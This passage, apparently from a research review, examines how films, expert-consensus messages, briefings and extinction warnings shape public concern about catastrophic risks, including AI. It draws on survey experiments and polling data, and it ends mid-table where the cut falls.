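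These differences of framing matter for a speculative catastrophic risk because "AI safety" can mean a faulty chatbot to one audience and the end of civilisation to another. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for frames without starting from a list of risks. They used software to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 by similarity of meaning, and discussed the groups in 57 interviews with people who work on AI. They found three recurring disputes: whether developers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge as systems grow, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary tool may find it hard to imagine humans losing control of it, however many articles mention the risk.

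### Why article counts don't measure effects on readers

A count of articles doesn't measure how many people read each one, and it can include articles that mention extinction only to make fun of the idea. The climate studies also suggest that the same coverage can worry one party's supporters and reassure the other's.

Counts of what the public writes can also mislead, because the people writing change over time. Suppose 100 enthusiasts post about a new AI system in December, and 80 of them are positive. In January they repeat their views, and 100 newcomers join them, of whom 40 are positive. The positive share falls from 80% to 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

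*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users from the two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics joined late. People with programming or mathematical skills tended to post early and favourably, while those whose jobs depended on writing posted later and less favourably. A researcher who saw only the overall trend might have concluded that critical news coverage was turning people against ChatGPT.

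To measure how news coverage affects readers, researchers need to know what particular people saw and how their survey answers changed afterwards. Studies of public attitudes to AI rarely combine the two. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on the subject and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only 3.2% analysed news media.

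## Experiments with films and statements of expert agreement

Researchers have tested vivid images and expert agreement, two popular explanations of why a danger wins attention. They have questioned audiences before and after a film, and they have shown a message to some participants and compared their answers with those of participants who did not see it.

### The Day After in 1983

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which a nuclear war devastates Kansas City and nearby Lawrence, Kansas. More than 80 million people watched, about a third of the country. Many expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. To test this, Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it aired. They described the results as "unexpected" in the subtitle of their paper, *Before and after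 the day after* (1986).

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Reports of several opinion polls had given the impression that the film changed little, but the two researchers asked different questions and found larger effects. The film and the controversy around it had a substantial effect on the salience of nuclear war. People also felt more passive about it, thought they were less likely to survive it, had less desire to survive it, and had less faith that they could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

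These results don't contradict the earlier polls, which mostly asked about government policy. A film can make people think more about a danger without changing their minds about what the government should do.

*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes a study of American high-school seniors that helps to explain why people felt both more helpless and more willing to act. Between 1975 and 1984, the students' worry about nuclear war was uncorrelated with their despair about it. Worried students took more interest in politics, while despairing students took less. A film that increases worry and despair could therefore both raise and lower people's interest in politics.

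Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who had not watched the film. They attribute this partly to the publicity. If they are right, comparing viewers with non-viewers will miss much of the effect. Suppose 40% of each group is worried beforehand, and afterwards 52% of viewers and 48% of non-viewers are. The gap between the groups is only 4 points, although worry among viewers rose by 12. But the 12-point rise also includes the effect of everything else that happened in those weeks, such as the Soviet Union walking out of arms talks three days after the broadcast.

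The same-evening surveys avoid that problem but have others. By 20 November, Americans had already heard weeks of argument about the film, so it had somewhat influenced even the "before" group. ABC also followed the film with a discussion in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the administration's policy and Carl Sagan said that a real war would be worse. According to Powell, the White House had prepared talking points for friendly columnists, hoping that viewers would support nuclear deterrence more after seeing the film. Answers after the broadcast may reflect the administration's rebuttal as well as the film.

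Powell also found that Americans' sense that nuclear war was close had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when ABC showed the film. Neither the film nor Sagan's warning about nuclear winter that autumn seems to have reversed the decline.

### The Day After Tomorrow in 2004

*The Day After Tomorrow* is a Hollywood disaster film in which global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on a new ice age within days. Researchers in three countries studied its audiences. Leiserowitz's essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, describes national surveys in the United States before and after the film's release. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) reports a survey of cinemagoers in six German cities, and *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports one at a cinema in Norwich, England.

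| Study | Who was compared | Concern or support for action | Judged likelihood | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz | Americans who saw the film and those who did not | 83% of viewers concerned about warming, 72% of others | Viewers more likely to think warming could cause an ice age | Survey after four months; the essay gives no result |
| Reusswig and colleagues | 1,118 people before and after viewing | Share calling climate measures expensive but necessary rose from 62% to 71% | Climate change seemed less probable | 149 people phoned after about four weeks; it still seemed less probable |
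| Lowe and colleagues | 301 people before and after viewing | Average concern rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Chance of experiencing climate change fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 | 11 people in discussion groups after a month; one said the feelings fade |

The American comparison has a weakness, since people who were already worried about the climate may have been more eager to see the film. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but these may not capture everything that draws someone to a film. The Norwich survey suggests the problem was small, at least there. Only 5% of the audience said they came because of an interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer.

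The German and British studies surveyed the same people before and after the film, but had no comparison group that watched a different film. Someone who fills in the same questionnaire twice in one evening may guess what the researchers hope to find. In Norwich, concern also rose about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film is not about, so part of the change may have come from a general mood. When asked about climate change, 61% gave the same answer both times, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned.

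The fall in judged likelihood conflicts with the simplest version of the availability heuristic, which predicts that people will think an event more likely once they can picture it. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that German viewers already thought of climate change as slow warming that would mainly harm distant countries. The film showed them sudden cold in New York, and some began to doubt the whole idea. About 80% thought the film exaggerated a scientifically sound core, but they couldn't tell where the exaggeration began.

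An image may therefore need to fit what people already believe, as Ungar argued about the hole in the ozone layer. *The Day After* had an advantage here. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that its viewers knew pictures of Hiroshima and that many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Film-makers have no such precedent to draw on for most speculative catastrophic risks.

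The effect on viewers also has to be spread over the whole population. Leiserowitz says that about 10% of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. If it caused the whole 11-point gap between viewers and others, it raised national concern by

0.10 × 11 = 1.1 percentage points

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not detect a change that small. Even among viewers, some effects were brief. Of the Germans whom the researchers later phoned, 55% said before the film that effective climate measures were expensive but necessary. That share rose to 67% just after the film and fell to 46% four weeks later, when most of the rest said such measures were not all that expensive.

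The film had a clearer effect on news attention. *Third in a 5-part series* (2015), an article reposted on a blog, cites Leiserowitz's finding that the film generated more than ten times as much coverage as the IPCC's 2001 report. But the coverage did not necessarily make climate change a priority. Leiserowitz's original article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), notes that both viewers and non-viewers expressed high concern about warming but less active worry, which may help explain why Americans ranked warming low among national problems.

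### One viewer in the White House

A film that has little effect on the average viewer could still matter if it affects a president. Reagan (1983) recorded in *Diary Entry* that he watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the public did. He called it "very effective" and said it left him "greatly depressed".

Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan did become more conciliatory towards Moscow afterwards, which gives this some support. But the film was only one of those events. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in November a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it might be cover for a real attack.

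The rest of the diary entry, which Gizmodo quotes, does not describe a change of mind. Reagan wrote that the United States had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. He already held both views. He had said in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and in November 1983 his government began deploying new nuclear missiles in Western Europe as planned.

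The historian Luc-André Brunet, in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on*, thinks it would be an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, though he counts it as one factor among many. Wittner gives more credit to critics of the arms race, saying that officials listened to them. If he is right, the film may have influenced policy more by helping a movement that was already pressuring Reagan than by affecting his feelings. The film upset Reagan, and his staff took it seriously enough to organise a response, but the record does not show that he made any decision because of it.

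### Telling people that experts agree

The best-tested expert-agreement signal is a short statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Most people guess a lower figure. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed that correcting this guess sets off a chain of changes, which they called the gateway belief model:

higher estimate of agreement → stronger belief in human-caused warming → more worry → more support for public action

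Each step may pass on only part of the change before it. Suppose the message raises someone's estimate of agreement by 12 points. If belief then rises by a fifth as much, worry by half as much as belief, and support by half as much as worry, the effect on support is

12 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.6 points

The model can therefore be correct even if the message does very little to increase support.

Critics doubt the later links. The legal scholar Dan Kahan re-examined the 2015 experiment and objected that people who had read the message and people who hadn't did not differ significantly in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The later links are hard to prove because the researchers randomized only who read the message, not who became more worried. They could be confident that the message changed people's estimates of agreement, but not that worry increased support for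 climate policy. People's politics may lead them both to worry and to support the policy, in which case making someone more worried would not make that person more supportive.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 10,527 people. One group read the 97% message and a control group read something else. The table gives the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The last column converts this to the share of the control group that scored below the average reader of the message, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, that share would be 50%.

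| Outcome | Cohen's d | Share of control group below the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect shrinks as the gateway model predicts, but it would also shrink if the message taught people a fact and did little else. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not measure all of the participants' beliefs beforehand and so could not trace the chain within individuals. It also gave only weak evidence that support stayed the same, since the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on support as if it had a positive one. Still, the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect implausible. Two earlier reviews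 of many experiments had found a similar pattern, with a moderate effect on estimates of agreement (0.56) and small effects on belief and worry (about 0.1). Some American studies did find increases in support.

The participants came from social media, and 68% had a university degree. On average they already estimated scientific agreement at 85%, which left little room for improvement, so the message might do more for people who start with a lower estimate. It corrected the estimates of right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists at least as much as other people's, mainly because these two groups' initial estimates were less accurate. The message therefore did not provoke the backlash that Carmichael and colleagues associated with liberal news coverage, perhaps because no politician delivered it.

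A third group also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. This did not make them more worried or more supportive than people who read only the 97% message. The researchers suggest that the 88% figure may reveal too much disagreement to be persuasive. Specialists agree far less about how likely most speculative catastrophes are, so climate change is close to a best case for this kind of message.

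### A one-minute briefing on nuclear winter

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) tested whether information about a speculative catastrophe changes what people want their government to do. In January 2023 an online polling company recruited 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Half first answered questions about nuclear winter and saw two graphics for one minute. The graphics summarised a study estimating that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

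| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Without the briefing | With the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |

Support fell by roughly a sixth in the United States and a seventh in Britain, a drop of only about three or four people in every hundred. Ingram describes the results as statistically significant, but on these counts neither country's result passes the usual 5% threshold. In a standard two-sided test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time in the American sample and 15% in the British one. Combining the countries lowers the figure to about 2%, which is reasonable evidence that the briefing had some effect.

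Support fell from 96 people to 66 among Democrats but rose from 62 to 65 among all other Americans, so the briefing seems to have changed the minds of Democrats only. In Britain, Conservative supporters accounted for half of the fall. Ingram highlights these two groups because their parties were in government, but only 65 Conservatives in total supported a strike, so chance could have strongly influenced the Conservative result.

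It is also unclear which part of the briefing mattered. The graphics showed deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, and the earlier questions had asked people to estimate the deaths from each. Someone might have turned against retaliation after thinking about the blasts alone. Everyone answered within minutes of the briefing, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until a real crisis.

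Ingram's survey also suggests that a burst of attention may have a small effect on public knowledge that lasts for decades. Few people said they knew a lot about nuclear winter, but more said they did from the debates of the 1980s, almost 40 years earlier (9.1% in the United States and 5.4% in Britain), than from recent media (7.5% and 3.2%).

### What forced exposure leaves out

Participants in an experiment read a message because a researcher shows it to them, but most would never see it otherwise. If a briefing like Ingram's lowered support for retaliation by 3 points among its readers, but only 2% of the public chose to read it, national support would fall by 0.06 points. The effect might be even smaller if those readers already knew about nuclear winter.

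The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson studied this problem with television news. They made some participants watch a political programme and let others switch to entertainment. The programmes had weaker effects when people had a choice, partly because those who preferred entertainment could avoid them. These people reacted more strongly when they had to watch. Experiments on warnings about catastrophe could include a similar free-choice group, which would show who pays attention as well as how the message affects them.

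Films partly avoid the problem because they are entertainment. Almost nobody in the Norwich cinema had come to learn about the climate, but the audience spent two hours watching a story about it. A report on the same subject would probably have reached very few of them.

Leiserowitz also has some evidence of what people did without a researcher's prompting. He and Philip Solomon Hart tracked visits to six websites about global warming from April to June 2004. Traffic rose 10 days before *The Day After Tomorrow* opened, when most people could have seen only trailers and news stories, and stayed high for about a month, until 19 days after the film's release. The visitors may already have cared about the climate.

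## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on warnings about AI than on warnings about climate change. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, of which only about 31 (12.4%) used survey experiments. Almost none of the empirical studies concerned artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The few tests of extinction warnings seem to contradict one another. When people have to choose between messages about AI, those about extinction come last, but people who simply read or hear such a warning often become more worried.

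### Choosing between 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would most motivate Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Over two days, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions online. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling.

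This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything as important. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose ten people see the same four messages:

| Message (invented figures) | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
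|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | (0 − 5) / 10 = −0.5 |

The scores add up to zero because each person picks one winner and one loser. In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance differences in who saw which messages should have had little effect.

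Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by the three about children, which did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Those about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A message can worry everyone and still get a low score. If all ten people in the example found every message alarming but extinction slightly less so, extinction would get a negative score. The test had no comparison group that saw no messages, and it didn't measure whether people changed their opinions or later signed a petition. The winning theme may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

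Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled the theme's average from zero to below zero. Better extinction messages might have scored higher.

The test also left out who was speaking. Warnings about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria got much of their force from the people who gave them, so an anonymous sentence about extinction may do worse than the same sentence from someone who builds AI.

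The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They were looking for a message that campaigns could use, which is a reason to treat their advice with some caution. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make messages about it score badly.

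### Do reminders of death repel people?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that thinking about death makes people anxious and they protect themselves by holding more tightly to what they already believe. A message such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book about advanced AI, might therefore catch people's attention but make them dismiss the danger.

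The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this effect for AI, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. Their focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Few subjects remind people of death more strongly, yet messages about children did very well. The theory itself is also questionable. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated a classic terror management experiment in 21 laboratories and found little sign that thinking about death made Americans more defensive of their country.

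Second, people underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubles every three months, it will be 65,536 times as great after four years. Someone who expects each quarter to add as much as the first will predict that it will be 17 times as great. Scenarios in which AI suddenly overtakes humanity may therefore feel unrealistic.

The third is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. It fits the results best. Most parents can imagine a chatbot harming their child and most workers can imagine losing their job, but nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

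Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk, but remained rare. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of three deaths, including Setzer's and Raine's. During the last jump, searches for "AI regulation" also rose, after being close to zero until then.

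This shows that the death of an identifiable person led more people to search Google than a statement by experts did. This is weaker evidence about extinction warnings in general, because someone worried about extinction might search for the name of a book or a scientist instead. The researchers call the search data illustrative and note that search patterns are volatile.

### What a warning changes

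Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The extinction headlines slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Terror management theory suggests instead that such warnings would make people defensive and leave them no more worried, or even less worried.

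A longer text can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

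The change in views about society is the more reliable result, because Hou and colleagues asked that question in the same words both times. They asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so the later questions may themselves have drawn more doubtful answers. They also did not compare the Doomsday readers with a control group. In the main part of their study, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, and describing the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", made almost no difference. The content of a warning may therefore matter more than its style.

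The largest changes came from a live event. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

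The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That makes the change look larger than it was, since 61% of people gave the same answer both times and the average rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had known little about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
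|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Two of the ten self-described experts account for the whole fall in the last row, so it could easily be chance. Respondents also reported their familiarity only after the talk, so someone impressed by the arguments might have decided they had known less than they thought.

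This audience was very different from the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The 89 respondents were about half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and those who left early or skipped the second survey may have been less convinced. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness after his hour-long talk, though the answers were anonymous. Nobody checked whether the change lasted, and Soares was one of the study's two authors.

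These results don't contradict the MaxDiff test, because a message can rank last among six themes and still make people who read it more worried. But like the climate experiments, these studies can't show how many people would avoid such a warning if they had the choice.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. If the warnings distract individuals, the numbers should be negative.

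| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative, and it comes close to statistical significance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, only the 0.18 in the first experiment remains significant, and the fall in perceived impact did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

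The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. But newspapers and committees have limited room for problems, unlike a participant, who can rate both dangers highly. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, the two dangers could compete for news coverage and committee time even if nobody's private concern falls. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

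The claim about institutions also needs causal evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates it into steps, including the claim that talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. Even if the warnings did attract investment, they may not have caused governments to neglect present harms. To test this, researchers could check whether hearings and research grants on discrimination by AI fell when those on extinction rose.

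### What experts' agreement would tell the public

The climate experiments gave people one clear figure, that 97% of climate scientists agree. No comparable experiment seems to have tested how the public reacts to learning that AI researchers agree or disagree about extinction risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest. It randomly assigned readings to 111 AI experts, and the readings included Bill Joy's essay and a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Because it tested how experts respond to arguments, it can't show how the public responds to expert opinion.

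*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is the latest figure the public might hear, but it is a less definite signal than the climate figure because it combines researchers who want a slower pace with those who want a halt.

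Surveys can give very different impressions depending on the question. In 2023 a survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes and defends this survey and three others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that asking such a question promotes the idea of an existential threat. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Their answers suggested that extinction was not their main worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents to the same survey thought AI had more benefits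 than risks, while 9% thought the reverse.

Experts show the same gap between concern and salience as the public. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as their main worry. The team asked its questions in the summer of 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. The surveys used different questions and samples, so comparing them with Sandle's figure can't show how many researchers have since changed their minds.

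Experts also disagree about which danger matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who were asked to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

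In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The experts gave a 62% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%. This fits Wiener's prediction that experts will worry more than the public about disasters nobody has experienced. But *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts saw less risk than the public across a wide range of possible developments, so which group worries more depends on the danger.

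In the gateway belief model, a message about expert agreement works by correcting people's estimates of how many experts agree. A headline reporting that 55% of AI researchers want to slow down could therefore alarm someone who had guessed 20%, but reassure someone who had guessed 80%.

Joint statements avoid this problem by reporting the number of signatures instead of a percentage. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September, prominent AI researchers backed a colleague's warning of extinction, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Such statements show who is worried but not how many of their colleagues disagree, which may make them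 more persuasive but less informative than surveys.

### Everyday harms or extinction first?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise, then use public pressure to win rules that also protect against catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause called "the environment".

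They admit the campaign may not work. A government could respond to the suicides with age limits on chatbots and do nothing more, or companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

The strongest reason for stating the extinction risk plainly is that few people would support an international halt to the most advanced AI over worries about homework or office jobs, since both problems have less drastic remedies. Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about jobs may also lose people's trust when their real concern comes out. The experiments give some support to stating the risk plainly, since extinction headlines increased concern about catastrophe without consistently reducing concern about present harms, and the newcomers at Harvard changed their views the most. Supporters of this approach can also point to a researcher's blunt resignation post in September 2026, which drew over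 110 million views according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), though view counts don't measure political support.

The better approach may depend on the policy a campaigner wants. Talking about children can probably win support for an audit law, because the law would protect them too, but a campaigner who wants a halt has to persuade people that the danger is large enough to justify one. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches by measuring support for particular laws some weeks after people heard each message.

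## Polls on AI and what they measure

Experiments show how people react to a warning from a researcher. Polls can show whether the public has grown more worried as real warnings appeared, but only if pollsters keep asking the same question, which they have rarely done for AI. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable opinion data covering many years is rare. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and still found a lack of good tracking studies.

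### General worry about AI

Four pollsters have each asked Americans the same general question about AI more than once. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how many people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a September reading. YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *AI* (2026) ask whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

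| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |
| Negative effects on society (YouGov) | – | – | – | 34% in December | 47% in June | 46% in April |

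Pew's measure of Americans' concern about AI has risen since 2021, including a 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. It has hardly moved since. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small changes after 2023 could be chance. The question can't show whether worried people have become more worried, because someone who went from mild unease to terror would give the same answer both times.

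The other pollsters found that opinion of AI became more negative during 2025 and early 2026. Gallup's figure rose, but only back to its 2023 level. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in a year, while the share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4. Many of the new pessimists may therefore have had no opinion before.

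These questions measure the general mood about AI, much of which concerns jobs. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same year. Opinion has worsened most among young adults. Gallup found that the share of those aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

### Worry about extinction

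YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) began a better series of polls on a speculative catastrophic risk. It measures how concerned Americans are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov asked the question again in November 2023, and MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the result from late 2024.

| Date of survey | People | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
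|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern in April 2026 was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier, with a dip in between. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. If two polls each have a margin of error of 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is

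√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 barely exceeds that, and the later rise to 45% falls well short of it.

Extinction also worried people less than other effects of AI. In the April 2026 survey, 18% of people were very concerned about extinction, while at least 37% were very concerned about each of the 15 other possible harms YouGov asked about. The most common concern was deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos or recordings, with 63% very concerned.

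YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. This is the opposite of what one might expect from Slovic's work on unfamiliar hazards. Using AI may make its future abilities easier to imagine, or people who already follow the subject may be more likely to use it.

### Why other polls report higher or lower numbers

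In other recent polls, the share of the public that believes in the danger ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. The lowest figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay from SmarterArticles, cites a Yahoo News survey, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll.

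| Poll | Date and sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
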